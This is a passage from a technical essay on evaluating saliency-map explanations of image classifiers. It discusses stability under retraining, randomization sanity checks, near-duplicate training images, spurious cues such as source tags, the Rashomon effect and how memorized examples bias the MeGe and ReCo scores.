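Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Pair the Dots*, did something similar for text with ordinary influence functions. They computed the saliency of each word in a test sentence, then estimated how each training sentence influenced the score of the most salient word. For the review "i loved it!", that word was "loved", and the most influential training sentences mostly contained "love" or "loved". In another review, a classifier wrongly focused on "best" in the phrase "the best way to hope". They traced this mistake to training sentences that use "best" as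 praise, such as one about "another best of the year selection".

Meng and colleagues' formula has the same three factors as the estimate of the removal effect. If the explained sentence were itself a training example, using it as the formula's training sentence would estimate the effect of removing it. They used the formula to trace explanations of test sentences back to the training data, not to test whether explanations stay the same after retraining.

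An example can be influential without containing the evidence in question. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without all the sentences that had a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. Examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but didn't always have the property. Similarly, a photograph with a strong influence on the eye-patch score might not show a panda's eyes at all.

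## When stability and generality come apart

The removal test invites two inferences: that many training examples support a stable heatmap, and that few support an unstable one. Either can fail.

### Heatmaps that depend mostly on the image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution methods ignore the network, as an edge detector does. They reset a trained network's weights to random values, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the new heatmaps with the original ones. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed, even after every layer had been reset.

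Another of their experiments comes closer to the removal test. They shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they fitted more than 95% of them. No pattern links the images to the shuffled labels, so these networks could only memorize. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. If a heatmap looks plausible even for a network that has only memorized, it can easily stay almost the same when one image is removed, and its stability is weak evidence of what the network learned.

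A tiny network shows where the outlines come from. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In an evenly colored area the nine values of $a$ are all the same, so neighboring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge some are on and others off, and the gradient changes. The panda's outline can therefore appear in the heatmap whether $w$ came from training or from a random number generator.

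Some similarity measures make this problem worse. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, in tests on a small image model for medical scans, RISE heatmaps kept a cosine similarity of nearly 1 after full randomization, although their rank correlation and the overlap of their top patches fell. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and roughly equal. If every value in both maps is 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 0.99 even though their patterns are unrelated. Almost any such map would therefore pass as stable in a removal test based on cosine similarity.

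Rank correlation avoids this problem, but some methods still do poorly when measured with it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backward through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a variant called SplitLRP on VGG16, an image classifier, and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between heatmaps from before and after randomizing the last three feed-forward layers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found a correlation of 0.454 for one LRP-type method after randomizing a whole vision transformer. It also compared the routes along which the score flowed backward before and after randomization. Across images, the change in these routes was almost unrelated to the change in the heatmap, so two networks can highlight the same pixels through quite different calculations.

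### How much the randomization tests prove

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, partly blame the test images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so an untrained network's heatmap may well mark the digit, which is also the right answer for a trained network. They therefore combined pairs of ImageNet photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso from one and a baboon from the other, and only the first group determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation marked both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. So the method's output does depend on the network, at least for images with competing objects.

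Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One is that noise helps a method pass the randomization test, because a map of random numbers has no correlation with any other map and so appears to respond perfectly to randomization. The removal test has the opposite bias, since random maps fail it and edge maps pass. That is a good reason to run both tests.

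Their other objection is that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain patch of sky, no upper layers can make the sky affect the output. Strongly active units also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units is five times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to the next layer. Given that the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it is about 6%. Binder and colleagues therefore accept randomization as a yes-or-no check of whether a heatmap depends on the network, but not as a way to rank methods.

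Heatmaps from seen and unseen predictors may also agree when both networks start from the same pretrained weights, because the lower layers they get from those weights are insensitive to the same parts of the picture.

The usual way to guard against uninformative maps is to require fidelity before looking at stability, as Fel and colleagues do, but whether a map passes depends on the fidelity measure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, counts the randomization test as a fidelity measure, and Guided Backpropagation did badly on it. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each heatmap scored highest and recorded the fall in the prediction, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects can still highlight pixels the network needs.

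ReCo, if computed with true rates, detects a pure edge detector. For methods only partly driven by the image, a baseline from untrained networks would help. If seen and unseen heatmaps have a rank correlation of 0.6, but heatmaps from trained and untrained networks reach 0.45, most of the agreement doesn't require any learning. Some of that 0.45 may be legitimate, since even an untrained network may respond more to a panda than to a blank wall. Pictures with two competing objects, like those of Yona and Greenfeld, would reduce this problem.

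### Near-duplicates

A stable and perfectly faithful heatmap can still depend on very few examples. In the four-example linear model, removing one of the two copies of the $(1,1)$ example left most of the second weight in place, because the remaining copy is the same observation.

The natural remedy is to remove similar examples together. Removing both copies takes the weight to zero. But the search for copies has to be thorough. With $r$ copies in the training set, the second weight is

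$$w_2 = \frac{9r}{5r+4}$$

Ten copies give a weight of 1.67. If someone finds and removes nine of them, the weight falls to 1.00, which is 60% of the original. Copies are harder to find in a real collection, because two photos of the same panda from slightly different angles may differ at nearly every pixel.

A test can also remove too many photographs. If someone deletes every photograph in which a panda's eyes are visible, the eye patches should lose their support however general they were. The test should therefore measure how many photographs must be removed before the heatmap changes. One could rank the training photographs by similarity to the explained one, or by estimated influence on the score of its eye patches, and retrain after removing the first 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. If the eye patches fade after ten removals, they depend on only a few photographs. Removing equal numbers of random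 photographs would show how much of the change comes from having less data.

This takes at least eight training runs for one explained photograph, before any repeats to deal with training noise. A version that needs less computation keeps the five-fold procedure but groups similar images first and puts each group in a single fold, instead of splitting the data at random. The predictor that didn't train on the panda photograph then won't have trained on its lookalikes either. If MeGe is much lower with grouped folds than with random ones, and the five predictors are still about equally accurate, lookalikes were probably raising the score. The groups shouldn't be so large that one fold contains, for example, every picture of a panda in snow, because the predictor trained without that fold would then face a kind of image it had never trained on.

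### A shared pattern that is the wrong one

Removing lookalikes doesn't help when hundreds of otherwise different images share the same flaw. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognized horses partly by a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the car a horse.

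A heatmap that marks the tag would probably do very well in the removal test. In the linear model, removing one of 50 copies of an example lowers the second weight by about 0.03%, whether the second feature stands for an animal's eyes or a line of text. The tag might even give a more stable heatmap than the horse would, because it looks much the same every time, while horses vary in pose, color and background.

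The explanation of the tagged photograph is general in that many training examples support it, and it describes the classifier correctly, but the relation between tags and horses holds in this collection of photographs and not in the world. Fel and colleagues write that explanations "can be trusted when they are algorithmically stable", which is too strong if "trusted" means that the evidence is a good reason for the label.

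Retraining on subsets of the same collection won't fix this unless someone suspects the tag and removes all the tagged photographs together. The alternatives are to edit the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, or to test the classifier on photographs from another source. Stability still helps decide what to repair. If removing the photograph from the training set makes the tag disappear from the heatmap, the problem may lie with that one photograph. If the tag stays, the whole collection probably needs cleaning.

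### When either of two cues is enough

An unstable heatmap can also mislead. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the correct output is that value. The predictor $f(x) = a x_1 + b x_2$ is then perfect whenever $a + b = 1$. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount at each step because the features are always equal, so $a - b$ never changes. Training that starts from weights of $(0.6, 0)$ ends at $(0.8, 0.2)$, and training from $(0, 0.6)$ ends at $(0.2, 0.8)$.

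The two gradient heatmaps rank the features in opposite orders, although every training example supports both. A million more examples wouldn't make the heatmaps agree. Removing an example doesn't cause the disagreement, because leaving one out while keeping the starting weights fixed wouldn't change either result. Correcting for training noise would reveal this, but MeGe doesn't correct for it.

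The statistician Leo Breiman called the general phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, that there is "often a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. For a loss $L$ and the best predictor $f^*$ in a class $F$, the Rashomon set contains every predictor that is nearly as good:

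$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied a closely related problem in 2020, which they called underspecification. The training data and the usual accuracy tests don't determine which of many predictors training returns, and these predictors may behave differently when deployed.

The networks of Black and colleagues fit this description, since they have similar accuracy but often quite different top features. These differences don't necessarily mean that the networks work differently inside. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats low agreement between attributions as evidence that models base a shared prediction on different features, but warns that this is not a causal claim about their internal mechanisms.

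Sometimes different attributions reflect a real difference between models. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compares policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its next action. The researchers used formal verification to confirm that the policies behaved identically in their original environment, but found that their saliency maps differed. The policies' behavior also diverged when conditions changed. Similarly, if one panda classifier relied on eyes and another on ears, they might disagree about a photograph with the ears cropped out.

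An alternative to averaging heatmaps over many networks is to keep only the features that every heatmap marks, but this can fail badly when cues are redundant. If half the heatmaps mark only the eyes and the other half only the ears, the combined heatmap is blank. The networks depend on the eyes or the ears, and neither an intersection nor an average shows this.

A range of importance values comes somewhat closer. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a measure by Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici of how much a feature's importance varies across a class of good models. The range might run from zero to very high for both the eyes and the ears. This would show that neither is indispensable, but not that a network without one must use the other. Computing the range requires exploring the Rashomon set. Researchers can now list or represent the whole set for some simple models,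 such as decision trees, but for deep networks they usually have to rely on a sample of training runs.

The pattern of disagreement can also help distinguish redundant cues from noise and memorization. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reruns the whole training and explanation process and measures how often two explanations of the same input differ by more than a chosen threshold. If a share $p$ of networks uses the eyes and the rest use the ears, two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for an even split and 18% for a split of nine to one. The distances between explanations should then cluster around two values, one small and one large, whereas ordinary noise would be more likely to spread them around a single value. If the two clusters appear among seen predictors as well as between seen and unseen ones, that would point to redundant cues. A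 memorized cue should instead separate the seen heatmaps from the unseen ones.

### Memorized examples that never reach the score

MeGe leaves out most memorized photographs, the very cases that the removal test is for, because the unseen predictor usually mislabels them.

To see how large this bias can be, suppose that networks memorize 10% of their training photographs. Seen predictors label these correctly 98% of the time, and unseen predictors 8%. For other photographs, the figures are 98% and 95%. Suppose also that the distance between a seen and an unseen heatmap is 0.9 for a memorized photograph and 0.2 for any other, whether or not the predictions agree. Finally, assume that the two predictors' errors are independent.

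Over all photographs, the mean distance is 0.27, which would give a score of 0.79. But memorized photographs make up less than 1% of the pairs that MeGe uses. The mean distance over all the pairs it uses is 0.21, so MeGe is 0.83, the same to two decimal places as if the networks had memorized nothing.

Most of the missing pairs go into the contradicting set, which ReCo compares with the agreeing pairs. Memorized photographs make up about 60% of this set, and their large distances look like the differences that should exist between heatmaps for opposing predictions. With true rates, ReCo is 0.59, but it would be 0 without the memorized photographs, because the other heatmaps are equally far apart whether or not the predictions agree. Memorization therefore greatly improves ReCo while leaving the other score almost unchanged.

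There is a reasonable case for leaving these photographs out. If the unseen predictor mislabels the panda photograph, that error already suggests memorization, without any need for a heatmap. Heatmaps add most when removing the photograph from training leaves the predicted label the same but changes the evidence for it, for instance when the seen predictor relies on a scratch and the unseen one on the panda's eyes. MeGe includes those cases. On this reading, it measures how stable explanations are for predictions that generalize, which is useful but narrower than its name suggests.

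Fixing this requires no more training. Every predictor should explain the photograph's correct class, and the results should include all photographs, with separate mean distances for those that the unseen predictor gets right and those it gets wrong. MeGe should be reported with the share of photographs that only the seen predictors get right, because a high score means much less if that share is large.

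The table sorts the main examples by how stable a heatmap is under retraining and how much of the training data supports it. It leaves out edge maps, which don't show the evidence the network used.

| | Many supporting examples | Few supporting examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable heatmap** | Eye patches in thousands of panda photographs, or a source tag on many horse photographs | A feature found only in a photograph and its near-duplicates |
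| **Unstable heatmap** | Eyes in one network and ears in another, when either is enough | A scratch in a single photograph |
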